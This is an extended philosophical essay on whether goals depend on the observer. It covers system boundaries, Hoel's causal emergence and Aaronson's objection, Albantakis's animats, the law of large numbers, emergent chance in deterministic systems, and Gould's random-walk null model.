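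Robertson and Prunkl defend the same point about thermodynamics. They argue that a relative quantity may be less fundamental but need not be subjective, because every observer agrees on its value once the frame is named. They are replying to Nozick's proposal that a quantity is more objective if it stays the same from every perspective. In one of their examples, Alice has filters that can separate two gases and Bob has none. With half a mole of each gas at room temperature, Alice can get up to about 1,700 joules of work by letting the gases mix through her filters, and Bob can get none. Alice and Bob assign different entropies to the mixing because their equipment differs, whatever either of them believes. Rovelli likewise points out that his knowledge of the molecules in a cup of tea is not what makes the tea cool.

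Moving a boundary doesn't alter events either. According to *Building the Observer into the System* (2014), erasing the line around a system doesn't change how it acts on the world, only whether we call the action the system's own. In Samengo's example, the molecules move the same way whether or not the observer includes the demon.

Kagan and colleagues prefer to classify systems by how they process information. Their lowest class reacts without memory, the next has internal states but fixed rules, and the highest, which they think agency requires, can change its own rules. But they put the classic on/off thermostat in the lowest class and the "bang-bang" thermostat, a kind of on/off thermostat, in the next. Perhaps they are thinking of the switch in one case and the whole control loop in the other. If so, their classification also depends on where the boundary is drawn.

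Still, goals are less orderly than the comparison with velocity suggests. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to the other by adding 30. A similar conversion is possible for Samengo's demon, because the bits that the gas loses must turn up in the memory. For most goals, no such rule is known. Bourrat and Barron compare their choice of environment to the reference-class problem in probability. A man's chance of dying this year depends on whether we class him as a 50-year-old, a smoker or a marathon runner. Each figure can be correct, but there is no general method for deciding which class to use.

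### Can we choose boundaries on principle?

One proposal is to draw the boundary around the system whose present state best predicts its own later state. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* explains that *n* variables can be divided into a system and its environment in 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 ways, so ten variables give 1,022 candidates. This method makes the boundary something to discover, although researchers still have to choose the variables and how far ahead to predict. It also finds individuals rather than goals, since a rock's present state predicts its later state very well.

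Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, come closer to goals. They ask how much of a system's information about its surroundings helps it keep existing, and test this by imagining that the match between system and surroundings is scrambled. Rocks swapped between fields would last just as well over a year, and a hurricane placed over a different stretch of warm ocean would be in much the same state an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die if they woke up in a random forest, because they would no longer know where the food is.

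The bird's score depends on the boundary, the time span and the starting probabilities. Over one second, for example, knowing where the food is would hardly affect its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing all three to maximise the score, which could identify agents automatically. This method is principled, but it counts information as valuable only if it helps the system survive. A homing missile's information about its target leads to its destruction, so it has negative value on this measure, as does the information a mutant bacterium has when it senses food and swims away from it. Someone who thinks the missile has a goal will therefore want a criterion other than survival.

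Samengo gave some ground in her replies to readers at FQXi. One reader argued that the line between a cell and its waste isn't arbitrary, because only the cell passes on what keeps replication going. She answered that following the cells rather than the waste also gives the simplest account of what happens next. She told another reader that the right subsystem "exists in nature, even if nobody observes it". This is a large concession, because if the subsystem and its fall in entropy exist without an observer, the observer only selects a goal-directed system that is already there.

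### How the five views answer

Nagel's definition fixes the boundary because it applies to named parts and a named state. If we change either, we are asking about a different system, but for any one choice an experiment can show whether the parts compensate. In field theory, moving the boundary, such as from a cell to the whole embryo, can turn an external source of direction into an internal one.

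Defenders of self-maintenance give the observer the least freedom to choose. On their view, an organism's parts determine its boundary by maintaining one another, and a gas does not acquire a goal when an observer leaves Maxwell's demon out of the description. They still need a time span long enough to see the parts being renewed. The selection view relies on history, which no observer can change, but its defenders have to decide how far back to look.

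Levin can accept many boundaries at once, so that moving the boundary picks out a different agent. The demon is an awkward case for his view, because the gas on its own shows persistence and plasticity. Someone who didn't know about the demon could predict the gas very well by treating it as an agent, so the gas would pass the practical test.

Dennett would be less troubled by that result. Assuming that "the gas wants to shrink" improves the predictions of an observer who cannot see the demon, and who would otherwise put the chance of finding all ten molecules on the left at 1 in 1,024, but it adds nothing for an observer who can see how the door works. On his view, some frames are better than others, and an observer can find out which by making predictions.

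The view that statistical regularity is a kind of purpose depends most on grain and time span. An even spread is a kind of arrangement, so it exists only for someone who groups arrangements into kinds, although Peirce thought that such kinds were real and not invented by the observer. An even spread also has to last to count as a final state. Suppose there is no demon, and someone photographs the ten molecules every second, which gives them time to mix between photographs. All ten will be on the left about once every 17 minutes on average, so the even spread is hardly final. With 100 molecules, the average wait is about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years.

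## Is one scale of description better than the others?

Observers would have less freedom to decide what has a goal if one scale of description were objectively better than the others. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks one scale often is better. He argues that causes can be stronger in a coarse description than in a detailed one, and that agents are real at the scale where causes are strongest. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, he says this is a way to claim that "your agent description is really real".

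### Atoms, neurons and desires

Hoel opposes the view that a person's desires are only shorthand for events among her atoms. Philosophers defend that view by arguing that if the motions of her atoms are enough to produce her next movement, her desire has nothing left to cause. This is called the exclusion argument.

Hoel replies that the atoms may be a poor guide to what happens next. Someone who knew the state of a woman's atoms at midday could not work out their state at midnight, because too much noise would intervene, but knowing only her habits would be enough to predict that she would be asleep. Hoel also imagines two linked groups of ten neurons. If six neurons in the first group fire, about six in the second will fire, but which six is nearly random. The number of neurons firing in the first group is therefore a good predictor of the number firing in the second, but which neurons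 fire in the first is a poor predictor of which fire in the second.

These examples don't yet show that the coarse description contains the stronger cause, because the two predictions are about different things. Anyone who has the list can count the neurons on it and predict that about six will fire next. Hoel needs a way to compare the strength of causes at different scales.

### Effective information in a system with eight states

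*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a measure called effective information. An experimenter puts a system into a state chosen uniformly at random and lets it take one step. Effective information is the number of bits of information that the chosen state gives about the next one. It is highest when every state leads reliably to a different next state. It is zero if the next state is completely random, or if every state leads to the same one.

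Suppose a system has eight states. When it is in any of states 1 to 7, it jumps at random to one of those seven, possibly the same one. When it is in state 8, it stays there.

If the experimenter starts the system in each state with probability 1/8, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the eight. Someone who doesn't know the starting state therefore has log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits, of uncertainty about the next state. Learning that the system started in state 8 removes all the uncertainty. Learning that it started in one of the other seven leaves log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits.

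We can now group states 1 to 7 into a single state, A, and call state 8 B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If the experimenter starts the system in A or B with equal probability, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit. Hoel calls this gain in effective information from grouping states "causal emergence".

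He explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy communication line. A sender who uses all eight states as separate signals tries to send 3 bits at each step, but the line scrambles seven of the signals. If she uses only two signals, "one of the first seven" and "the eighth", she sends 1 bit at each step, and it always arrives.

The gain can also occur without randomness. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson describes a system in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, while state 8 again stays put. The results are still 0.54 bits for the detailed description and 1 bit for the higher-level one. The detailed description loses information because seven starting states have the same outcome.

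### The main objection

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, objects that Hoel changes the experiment along with the description. The experimenter chooses state 8 one time in eight in the detailed calculation, but half the time in the grouped calculation.

She could make the second choice without grouping anything. Suppose she gives state 8 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other states a probability of 1/14. In the system with random jumps, the next state has the same probabilities, so its uncertainty is about 2.40 bits. Knowing that the system started in a particular one of the first seven states leaves 2.81 bits of uncertainty about the next state, while knowing that it started in state 8 leaves none. Each case has a probability of 1/2, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 1.40 bits. The difference is 1 bit, so the detailed description now also gives 1 bit.

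| How the experimenter chooses the start | Detailed description (bits) | Grouped description (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among the eight states | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Evenly between the two groups | 1 | 1 |

Hoel compares the 0.54 at the top left with the 1 at the bottom right. The difference disappears if the experimenter chooses interventions in the same way for both descriptions, so the whole gain comes from changing the interventions. When they are chosen in the same way, the detailed description can never do worse, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to. Aaronson therefore calls the gain "a normalization issue".

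### Hoel's reply

Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that interventions should be spread evenly over the states of whichever scale is being tested. He uses the example of a light switch. Suppose seven-eighths of the possible arrangements of its atoms count as "up" and the rest as "down". Someone who put the switch up half the time and down half the time would find 1 bit of information if the bulb always followed. If she instead gave every arrangement of atoms an equal chance, the switch would be up seven times in eight and she would find only 0.54 bits. The figure is lower because of how many arrangements count as "up" and "down", which has nothing to do with how well the switch controls the bulb.

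Hoel also rejects the opposite solution, in which the experimenter chooses evenly between the groups in the detailed description too. He thinks this treats the detailed description as if it were already the coarse one.

The switch example is a good argument about how to run experiments. Researchers testing a drug also divide patients between treatment and control without counting the molecular states that each condition covers. But the switch example doesn't show that the detailed description leaves out a cause. Someone who can set every atom can still run the even test of the switch and will get the same 1 bit. The grouping is useful for identifying which test is informative, but it doesn't give the switch any power that its atoms lack.

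Hoel admits that nobody has proved effective information to be the best measure of causal strength, and he considers this a more serious criticism than Aaronson's. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), Comolatti and Hoel respond by testing a dozen measures from fields including philosophy, statistics and psychology. Their main example is a system that keeps moving between two groups of eight states. They chose interventions in three ways: evenly across states, according to how often the system visits each state, and only among states similar to the actual one. By every measure, the grouped description had stronger causes in some cases. But grouping did not increase overall effective information when they weighted states by how often the system visits them, which is what Aaronson's argument would lead us to expect.

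The measures agree largely because nearly all of them combine sufficiency (how reliably a cause produces its effect) with necessity (how unlikely the effect would be without that cause). For example, one measure is how much a cause raises the probability of its effect. In the eight-state system with random jumps, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7, while the other seven states lead there with an average probability of 6/49. State 1 therefore raises the probability by only 1/49, or about 0.02. Being in group A, by contrast, raises the probability of being in group A next from 0 to 1. Any measure built from sufficiency and necessity is likely to give the groups a higher score here, so the dozen results are not independent evidence.

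### When the detailed description wins

Grouping states cannot increase effective information if every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. With eight such states, the detailed description has 3 bits of effective information, which is the maximum, and any description with fewer states has less. If the basic laws of physics work like this, grouping would not increase the effective information of a complete description of the universe.

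Some physicists therefore object that noise is only a name for whatever a model leaves out. Larissa Albantakis, who developed the theory of causal emergence with Hoel and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, told Quanta Magazine that a complete prediction of the universe would still not identify the separate things in it. She thinks we need causes to identify them. In a discussion at FQXi, Hoel accepts that causal emergence cannot occur in a reversible system taken as a whole. He usually answers that scientists almost always study open systems, which are subject to outside disturbances.

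That answer is reasonable, but it makes the best scale depend on where a researcher draws the system's boundary. A brain is noisy when she leaves out the air, light and blood that affect it. If she included everything that affects it, the noise might disappear, and so might the advantage of the coarse description.

### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) tries to make the theory less dependent on interventions that set every state equally often. The new theory also no longer has to pick a single best scale. It scores a description by its sufficiency and necessity, or by more general, information-based versions of these measures. The information-based score is the number of bits the starting state carries about the next state, divided by the maximum possible for that number of states, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two.

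The detailed description of the eight-state system with random jumps therefore scores 0.54/3, or 0.18, while the grouped description scores 1. Hoel still recommends intervening evenly at each scale, but the gain no longer depends on this. If the experimenter uses the same interventions for both descriptions, the grouped one still scores three times as high. The grouped and detailed scores are 1 and 0.33 if she chooses evenly between the groups, and 0.54 and 0.18 if she chooses evenly among the eight states.

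This meets Aaronson's demand for equal treatment, but the gain now has a different source. With the same interventions, both descriptions carry the same number of bits, and the grouped one scores higher only because Hoel divides its bits by 1 and the detailed one's by 3. The detailed description scores lower because it distinguishes seven states that all have the same consequences. Those states have the same consequences whichever grouping an observer prefers. This shows that the extra detail is irrelevant to what happens next, but not that the group has causal power beyond that of its members.

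Hoel's best example of irrelevant detail is a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The reading depended on the room's temperature but not on the exact positions of its particles, since countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. The temperature is therefore a better candidate for the cause of the reading than the particles' exact arrangement. Dennett could agree, since he would count the temperature as a real pattern in the particles.

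In the new theory, Hoel also divides the credit between scales. Suppose a researcher merges the first seven states one at a time and uses even interventions at each stage. The score rises from 0.18 to 0.21, 0.25, 0.31, 0.41, 0.58 and finally 1. Hoel treats each rise as the contribution of the scale produced by that merger, so the last merger accounts for about half of the total gain and the intermediate descriptions account for the rest. Under the earlier theory, only the two-state description would have been chosen.

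The earlier theory also missed some cases. If eight states form two groups of four, and the system jumps at random within whichever group it is in, treating each group as a single state leaves effective information at 1 bit but raises the new score from 0.33 to 1.

Hoel acknowledges that the contributions depend on the order in which a researcher merges the states, and that he has not yet found a way to combine different orders. Checking every grouping is also practical only for small systems, because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways.

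Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, argue that a description can be best only by a criterion someone has chosen. Choosing the grouping with the highest score makes the result less arbitrary, but the researcher still has to decide how to score groupings and which ones to allow. Several groupings may tie for the highest score, and that score may still be lower than the detailed description's. Liu and Zhang reduce two 450-node networks to nine communities each. The reduction makes one network more cohesive and the other less cohesive, which shows that a coarser description is not always better, even for a fixed purpose.

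They also report the criticism that a grouping can have high effective information and still misdescribe how the system changes. If someone grouped states 7 and 8 in the eight-state system, for example, the system's next state would depend on which of the two it was in. Hoel's 2025 theory excludes groupings that fail in this way.

### Simulated creatures that seem to have goals

Even if researchers agreed on the best causal scale, they would still need to know whether anything at that scale has a goal. Albantakis (2017) studies this question in *A Tale of Two Animats* using simulated creatures, called animats, whose goal seems obvious. Blocks fall one at a time through a small grid, drifting left or right, while an animat moves sideways underneath. The animat scores points by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide.

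Each animat has a tiny network of on/off elements for a brain, with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. The experiment began with 50 separate populations of animats whose brains had no connections. In each generation, the animats that did better left more offspring, and random mutations changed the wiring. After 60,000 generations, 13 populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

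Anyone watching a perfect animat could say that it is trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and this would correctly predict whether it catches each block. Yet animats that did equally well had evolved two different kinds of brain. In six of the 13 populations, the brains contained loops, so elements could affect one another. In the other seven, signals passed only from the sensors towards the motors.

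Albantakis interprets the difference with integrated information theory, which Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ, measures roughly how much of a system's influence on itself would be lost if someone cut the system at its weakest point. A network with only one-way connections has a Φ of zero, because its earlier parts affect the later ones but not the reverse. On this theory, such a brain is a chain of switches, and any boundary that an observer draws around it is arbitrary. In the looped brain that Albantakis examines most closely, two hidden elements form a unit with its own boundary, which excludes the sensors and motors.

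Albantakis therefore separates the goals an observer sees from goals intrinsic to the system. The observer gets the idea of catching small blocks from the rule the experimenter used to select the animats. He can also look for brain signals that match the size of a block, but he has to choose size as the thing to look for, and the brain may not use the information he finds. In a similar task, even larger animats, with ten hidden elements, carried only about 0.6 bits of information about such features beyond what their sensors were currently detecting. Albantakis argues that an intrinsic goal would have to make a difference within the system, and that there must first be a single system for it to belong to.

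The experiment shows clearly that success at a task does not reveal how a creature is organised inside. Albantakis draws her conclusion that a goal requires loops in the brain from the theory, not from the experiment. The animats without such loops still have a loop that runs through their surroundings, because each move changes what their sensors detect, and that affects the next move. Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably call both kinds of animat purposeful for this reason. Albantakis does not claim that the animats with loops in their brains have intrinsic goals either. She thinks such goals would need an enormous number of mechanisms, and the small unit she describes has at most three.

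### An agent at the coarser scale

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) built an animat from 72 simple logic gates and also described it as seven larger units: two sensors, two motors and three inner units. The animat catches blocks three or six units wide, avoids those four or five units wide, and is right 97.7 per cent of the time. In the state they analysed, Φ was 0.032 for the 43 gates inside the inner units and 0.213 for the three inner units described as wholes.

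They then looked for the cause of a move to the left, which happens when one motor is on and the other is off. Among the gates, they found one cause for the first motor being on and another for the second being off, but none for the combination. Among the larger units, they found that the state of one sensor and two inner units caused the combination itself.

This is the most direct support for the claim that agents belong to a coarser scale, because a move to the left is the combination itself. But Albantakis and colleagues started with the larger units and filled each with gates that reproduced its behaviour. They therefore found a scale they had built in, which is a useful check on the method but weak evidence about animals. They also could not test every possible grouping, so another might have a higher Φ.

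Φ also doesn't show what the animat is trying to do. The motors send no signals back to the inner units, so swapping the two motors would leave Φ the same in any given state. But the animat would step right where it used to step left, and would presumably miss blocks it used to catch.

### What a best causal scale would prove

Effective information likewise does not show whether a system has goals. State 8 in the eight-state system could represent an animal that has reached safety or a stone at the bottom of a well, and the calculation would be the same. Hoel suggests that effective information might identify the natural scales of rocks, tsunamis and planets. If so, a peak at some scale does not indicate a goal, because rocks would have such peaks too.

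In his remarks about purpose at FQXi, Hoel uses the example of Shakespeare's Romeo, whom William James had contrasted with iron filings. A wall stops the filings from reaching a magnet, but Romeo finds a way round a wall to reach Juliet. Hoel says that some of the causal connections between states of Romeo's brain exist only because his actions change his surroundings, which then affect his brain. He calls these connections teleological, but remains neutral on whether the teleology is real or only apparent. This idea is much closer to the feedback that guides a torpedo than to a score for the best scale, and Hoel had not yet given it a full formal definition.

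Finding the scale at which causes are strongest could still help researchers decide where to look for an agent. Albantakis guesses that causes in the brain may be strongest at the scale of columns of about 100 neurons. If experiments confirmed this, researchers testing whether an animal was pursuing food would have a good reason to disturb whole columns instead of single cells. They would still have to see whether the animal then found another way to the food.

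Suppose economists found that weekly wheat prices and grain stocks affected the following week's market more than individual trades did. They would know which variables to change to influence the market, but they still wouldn't know whether it was trying to reach a particular price.

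## How random events produce predictable totals

The total amount of wheat sold in a week can be easier to predict than the size of a single sale, because a total combines many events whose departures from the average partly cancel out. Coin tosses show how this works and when it fails.

### Why the share of heads settles down

Nobody can reliably predict one toss of a fair coin, but a million tosses will almost certainly give very nearly 50 per cent heads. By the law of large numbers, if independent events each have the same probability of an outcome, then with enough events the share with that outcome is very likely to be close to that probability.

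If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average for a fair coin is 0.5, and every toss is 0.5 away from it. The variance of one toss is the square of that distance, 0.25. The variances of independent tosses add up, so *n* tosses have a variance of 0.25*n*. The square root of this, 0.5√*n*, is the standard deviation, or typical error, of the number of heads. Dividing by *n* gives the typical error in the share of heads, 0.5/√*n*. This error is 5 percentage points for 100 tosses, 0.5 for 10,000 and 0.05 for a million.

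Earlier tosses of a fair coin do not affect later ones. Suppose the first 100 tosses give 60 heads. The next 9,900 should give about 4,950, which makes 5,010 in all, or 50.1 per cent. The ten extra heads are still there, but they are now only 0.1 per cent of the total. Although nothing pushes the share of heads back towards a half, someone who plotted only that share would see it return after a disturbance, which looks like persistence.

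The same arithmetic explains much of the regularity in the suicide figures that impressed Buckle. If rare, independent events average 240 a year, the yearly total typically varies by about √240, or 15, so it should fall between 210 and 270 in about 19 years out of 20. All five of Buckle's London totals fell in that range. Totals set by a fixed yearly quota should have varied less.

### When events influence one another

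Correlation measures how closely two events go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. A correlation of 0.01 is almost undetectable in a single pair of fair coins, which would match 50.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. But if every pair of tosses has this correlation, the total of many tosses becomes much harder to predict.

If every pair among *n* coin tosses has correlation *r*, the variance of the share of heads is (0.25/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). As *n* grows, this approaches 0.25*r*, so for *r* = 0.01 the typical error never falls below √0.0025, or 5 percentage points.

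| Number of tosses | Typical error if independent (points) | Typical error if every pair has a correlation of 0.01 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

A hidden common cause can produce this correlation. Suppose someone has two bent coins, one with a 55 per cent chance of heads and the other with a 45 per cent chance. She picks one at random and uses it for every toss. The share of heads will settle at about 55 or 45 per cent, but nobody can tell in advance which. However many times she tosses the coin, the share will be no closer to half, on average, than after 100 tosses of a fair coin.

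Errors in a crowd's estimates also cancel less when they are correlated. Suppose 10,000 traders estimate next year's wheat price, and each is typically wrong by $20 a tonne, as often too high as too low. If their errors are independent, the average estimate is typically wrong by only 20 cents. If reading the same harvest report gives every pair of errors a correlation of 0.01, the average is typically wrong by about $2. In a panic, when traders sell because others are selling, the correlation may be far higher.

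Random events that influence one another disrupt the total less if each affects only a few others. Gluing 10,000 coins together in pairs that always land the same way raises the typical error in the share of heads only from 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, and the error still shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows. The marriage totals that Kant cited could be steady for this reason, since most couples affect only a few others. But a large population is not enough to make the course of history predictable, because a war changes the prospects of every couple at once, and one invention or revolution can change the conditions for everything that follows.

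### A spun wheel

The law of large numbers takes the probability of each event as given. The method of arbitrary functions, which dates from the late nineteenth century, helps explain how such a probability could arise even if every event has a definite physical cause.

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, applies the method to a wheel with equal red and black sections and a fixed pointer. The speed of the spin determines the colour at which the wheel stops. As the speed increases, narrow bands of speeds that give red alternate with narrow bands that give black. Any small range of speeds that covers several bands therefore contains about as many red speeds as black ones. Strevens calls this property microconstancy and the proportion of red speeds the strike ratio for red. The ratio is a half here, and would be a third if a third of the sections were red.

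Suppose a croupier's speeds cluster around a favourite value. Below that value, faster spins are slightly more common than slower ones, so there might be 100 spins in one red band and 102 in the black band just above it. Above the favourite value, a red band might have 102 spins and the next black band 100. These small differences largely cancel, so about half of all spins give red. A stronger croupier with a different favourite speed would also get red about half the time. The functions are called "arbitrary" because almost any smooth distribution of speeds gives this result.

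The result may still not hold. A croupier who could control the speed well enough to use only speeds from the red bands would get red every time. A wheel that wobbles as it turns may not be microconstant.

Strevens adds that even if red has a probability of a half, we can expect it on about half of 100 spins only if the spins are independent, or nearly so. A tiring croupier may spin the wheel somewhat more slowly each time, so that the speeds are related. The wheel can still produce independent colours if the combinations of successive speeds are also smoothly distributed. A market may have no comparable mechanism, because a rumour that reaches every trader tends to push them all in the same direction.

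### Accidents and guiding hands

Some frequencies are accidental. Strevens imagines a country that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. If it had held more elections, there is no particular reason to expect that 10 per cent of the winners would have been called James. But if someone made another 500 draws from an urn in which half the balls are red, about half the draws would probably be red. The wheel's physical structure explains why its frequencies, like the urn's, would hold up in further trials. The wheel never adjusts anything to produce its share of red, although it resembles a plastic system in that many different speeds lead to the same share.

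De Canson (2022) points out in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* that the method needs a probability distribution of speeds as well as the physics. If that distribution describes only someone's beliefs, so does the resulting probability of red. Strevens agrees that the physics is not enough, and he adds facts about how often actual spins have various speeds. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, starts instead from what it would be reasonable to believe about the speeds.

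De Canson's objection seems correct, but it does not show that anything guides the outcome, because the speeds only have to be smoothly spread and nobody needs to choose them with the colours in mind. In *Stable regularities without governing laws?*, Filomeno asks whether stable regularities could arise even if no laws guided the system. He replaces the laws with a randomly generated sequence of states and argues that similar patterns could still appear, although he doubts that he has removed every assumption about how the system changes.

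### Randomness that depends on scale

A process can also be deterministic in a detailed description and random in a coarse one. One such process doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole part and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, because doubling 0.6 gives 1.2, which becomes 0.2. Each number determines the next. A coarser description records only whether each number is in the left half of the range (L, below 0.5) or the right half (R). In this example, the record begins L, R, L, L, R, R.

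This record gives the starting number in binary, with L for 0 and R for 1, and each doubling shifts the digits one place to the left. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible records with *n* entries, and the starting numbers that produce each one form an interval of length 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. If someone picks the starting number at random, with intervals of equal length equally likely, then all records of a given length are equally likely, as with fair coin tosses.

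The past entries therefore don't help predict the next one. Someone who has seen L, R, L knows that the starting number is between 0.25 and 0.375. The next entry is L if the number is in the lower half of that range and R if it is in the upper half. The long-run share of Rs is still predictable, with the same typical error as for coins.

This result depends on how someone picks the starting number, much as the result for the wheel depends on the speeds. A start of exactly 1/7 gives L, L, R over and over, so the share of Rs stays near a third. But if someone picks the starting number at random, the probability that the share fails to approach a half in the long run is zero.

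Measuring the starting number more precisely only delays the point at which the entries become unpredictable. Each doubling doubles any error, so an observer who knew the starting number to one part in a billion could predict only about the first 30 entries. Recording quarters instead of halves does not help much either, because a number in the first quarter is equally likely to lead to one in the first or second quarter.

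### Chance above and determinism below

Philosophers distinguish objective chance, which is a feature of the world, from probability that reflects someone's incomplete knowledge. David Lewis held the traditional view that a deterministic world has no objective chances between 0 and 1. List and Pivato (2015) argue in *Emergent Chance* that a deterministic world can have such chances at a coarser level of description.

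List and Pivato call a system deterministic if its history up to any moment allows only one continuation. The doubling rule is deterministic in the detailed description but not in the coarse one, where the history L, R, L can continue with either L or R. Their example is a variant of the doubling rule in which a number *x* above a half becomes 2 − 2*x*. They show that the coarse description stays random however finely an observer divides the range, as long as the number of divisions is finite.

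List and Pivato then ask whether the probabilities in the coarse description count as chances. They adapt six requirements from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who argues that chance and determinism are incompatible. One is that a person who learns the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen, whatever else she knows about the past. In a deterministic world, full knowledge of the past would make her certain of the outcome, so its chance could not be a half. List and Pivato reply that, at the coarse level, knowing the full past means knowing only the record of Ls and Rs, which leaves her exactly as uncertain as before.

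Two dice illustrate the difference between chance and ignorance. Before a gambler throws them, even a complete record of everything that has happened at the everyday level leaves a 1 in 36 chance of two ones. After the dice have landed behind a screen, someone who cannot see them should still give two ones a probability of 1 in 36, but this probability reflects her ignorance rather than chance, because a complete record would now include the result.

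Determinism and randomness can also alternate from one scale to the next. Water molecules may follow deterministic laws, while a speck of dye that they jostle seems to wander at random under a microscope. The overall concentration of dye still changes predictably. List and Pivato prove that any random process could arise from a finer deterministic one. The finer process could work like a book that contains the random process's whole history, with a clock that determines which page is open. List and Pivato also prove that any deterministic process could arise from a finer random one, by adding a random detail that does not affect the coarser description. The book is unrealistic, but the proofs show that randomness at one scale does not logically imply randomness at a finer one.

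### Is it really chance?

A critic will say that the chance of a half is still ignorance, since anyone who knew the starting number could predict every entry. List and Pivato answer that this is a category mistake, because the coarse description cannot state the starting number. Their answer seems hasty. "The fifth entry is R" is true for exactly 16 intervals of starting numbers, so the two descriptions are easy to translate between. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, makes a related objection to List's similar account of free will, arguing that physical determinism does carry over to the higher level.

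List and Pivato also say that their critic cannot distinguish a future throw of the dice from one already made behind a screen. But the critic can reply that looking behind the screen would remove his ignorance of the hidden throw, while predicting the future one would require measuring the dice, the gambler's hand and the air in microscopic detail. The two cases do differ, but they may just involve different kinds of ignorance.

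Eagle (2019), in *Chance, Determinism, and Unsettledness*, raises a more difficult objection, that no outcome can be both determined and a matter of chance. An outcome determined by the past and the laws of nature is already settled, and chance requires that it not be settled yet. In his view, appealing to levels is a weak reply, because leaving the facts that settle an outcome out of a description does not make the outcome unsettled.

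Eagle offers defenders of deterministic chance a better reply, based on some philosophers' view that laws merely summarise everything that ever happens, past and future. Suppose the chance of heads is a half because about half of all tosses, past and future, land heads. If every future toss landed heads, the law would turn out to have been different. On this view, the laws are not yet settled, so the past and the laws together do not settle the future. This reply is consistent, but anyone who thinks that laws govern events instead of summarising them cannot use it.

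Another reply is that "chance" always means chance relative to certain facts. In *Chance and Context*, Handfield and Wilson propose that the same event has a range of chances, each relative to a different body of evidence, and that chances based on finer evidence override those based on coarser evidence. Eagle notes a drawback of such views, which is that as soon as someone mentions that the world is deterministic, that fact becomes part of the background and the chance of a half disappears.

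Handfield and Wilson's proposal still seems the best way to defend the important part of List and Pivato's argument. It explains why someone who knew the starting number should ignore the chance of a half, and it lets the chance be objective for everyone else. Anyone who has only the record of Ls and Rs and keeps betting as if R had a probability of 0.6 can expect to lose money. Bhogal's *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance* allows critics to call this another kind of objective probability instead of "chance", and much of the remaining dispute is then about which term to use.

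### More boys than girls

The physician John Arbuthnot found that London had recorded more newborn boys than girls in each of 82 years. If a majority of boys and a majority of girls were equally likely each year, the probability of this would be about 1 in 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. In 1710 Arbuthnot presented the pattern as evidence of divine providence, but a slight bias in individual births can explain it. Suppose there are 10,000 births a year and each has a 51.5 per cent chance of being a boy. The standard deviation of the yearly share of boys is then 0.5 percentage points, so girls would outnumber boys only about once in 740 years. The probability of 82 years in a row with more boys would be about 90 per cent.

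Bhogal gives the evolutionary explanation for the bias itself. Natural selection tends to even out the numbers of males and females at maturity, and because more boys die young, it favours a small excess of boys at birth. On the selected effects view, the bias might therefore have a function. The evidence for this would come from its history of selection, since the yearly majority would be just as reliable if the bias were a useless by-product of chemistry.

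Whether individual events are random doesn't determine whether a system has a goal either. A bacterium's path towards food and the record of Ls and Rs both look random from one step to the next, but only the bacterium could plausibly have a goal. If biologists discovered that the positions of its molecules determined every turn, the bacterium would still reach food, and the case for saying that it seeks food would be just as strong.

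## When does a predictable trend count as pursuit of a goal?

Random steps can add up to steady progress in one direction even when nothing favours that direction. Anyone who thinks that evolution or a market is pursuing a goal first has to find out how much of the trend would appear without one.

### A trend with no direction in it

Suppose a woman starts beside a wall and tosses a fair coin before every step. She steps away from the wall on heads and towards it on tails, except that she always steps away when she is right beside it. After *n* steps, her average distance from the wall is about √(2*n*/π), or roughly 0.8√*n*, step lengths. That is about 8 step lengths after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000.

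Without the wall, the walker would be equally likely to end up on either side of her starting point, so her average progress would be zero. The wall in effect folds the left half of the possible outcomes onto the right half. It pushes her only when she is touching it, and everywhere else each step is as likely to take her back as further out. After 10,000 moves, about 9 per cent of walkers would be within 10 steps of the wall.

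The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard staggering beside a wall. He was proposing a null model, which leaves out any goal to test how much of a pattern would arise without one. Birds, for example, may have started close to the smallest size at which a bird can live. As they split into more species, some could become much larger but none could become much smaller. Their average size would then rise even if increases and decreases were equally common. The same argument applies to complexity if the first living things were about as simple as living things can be.

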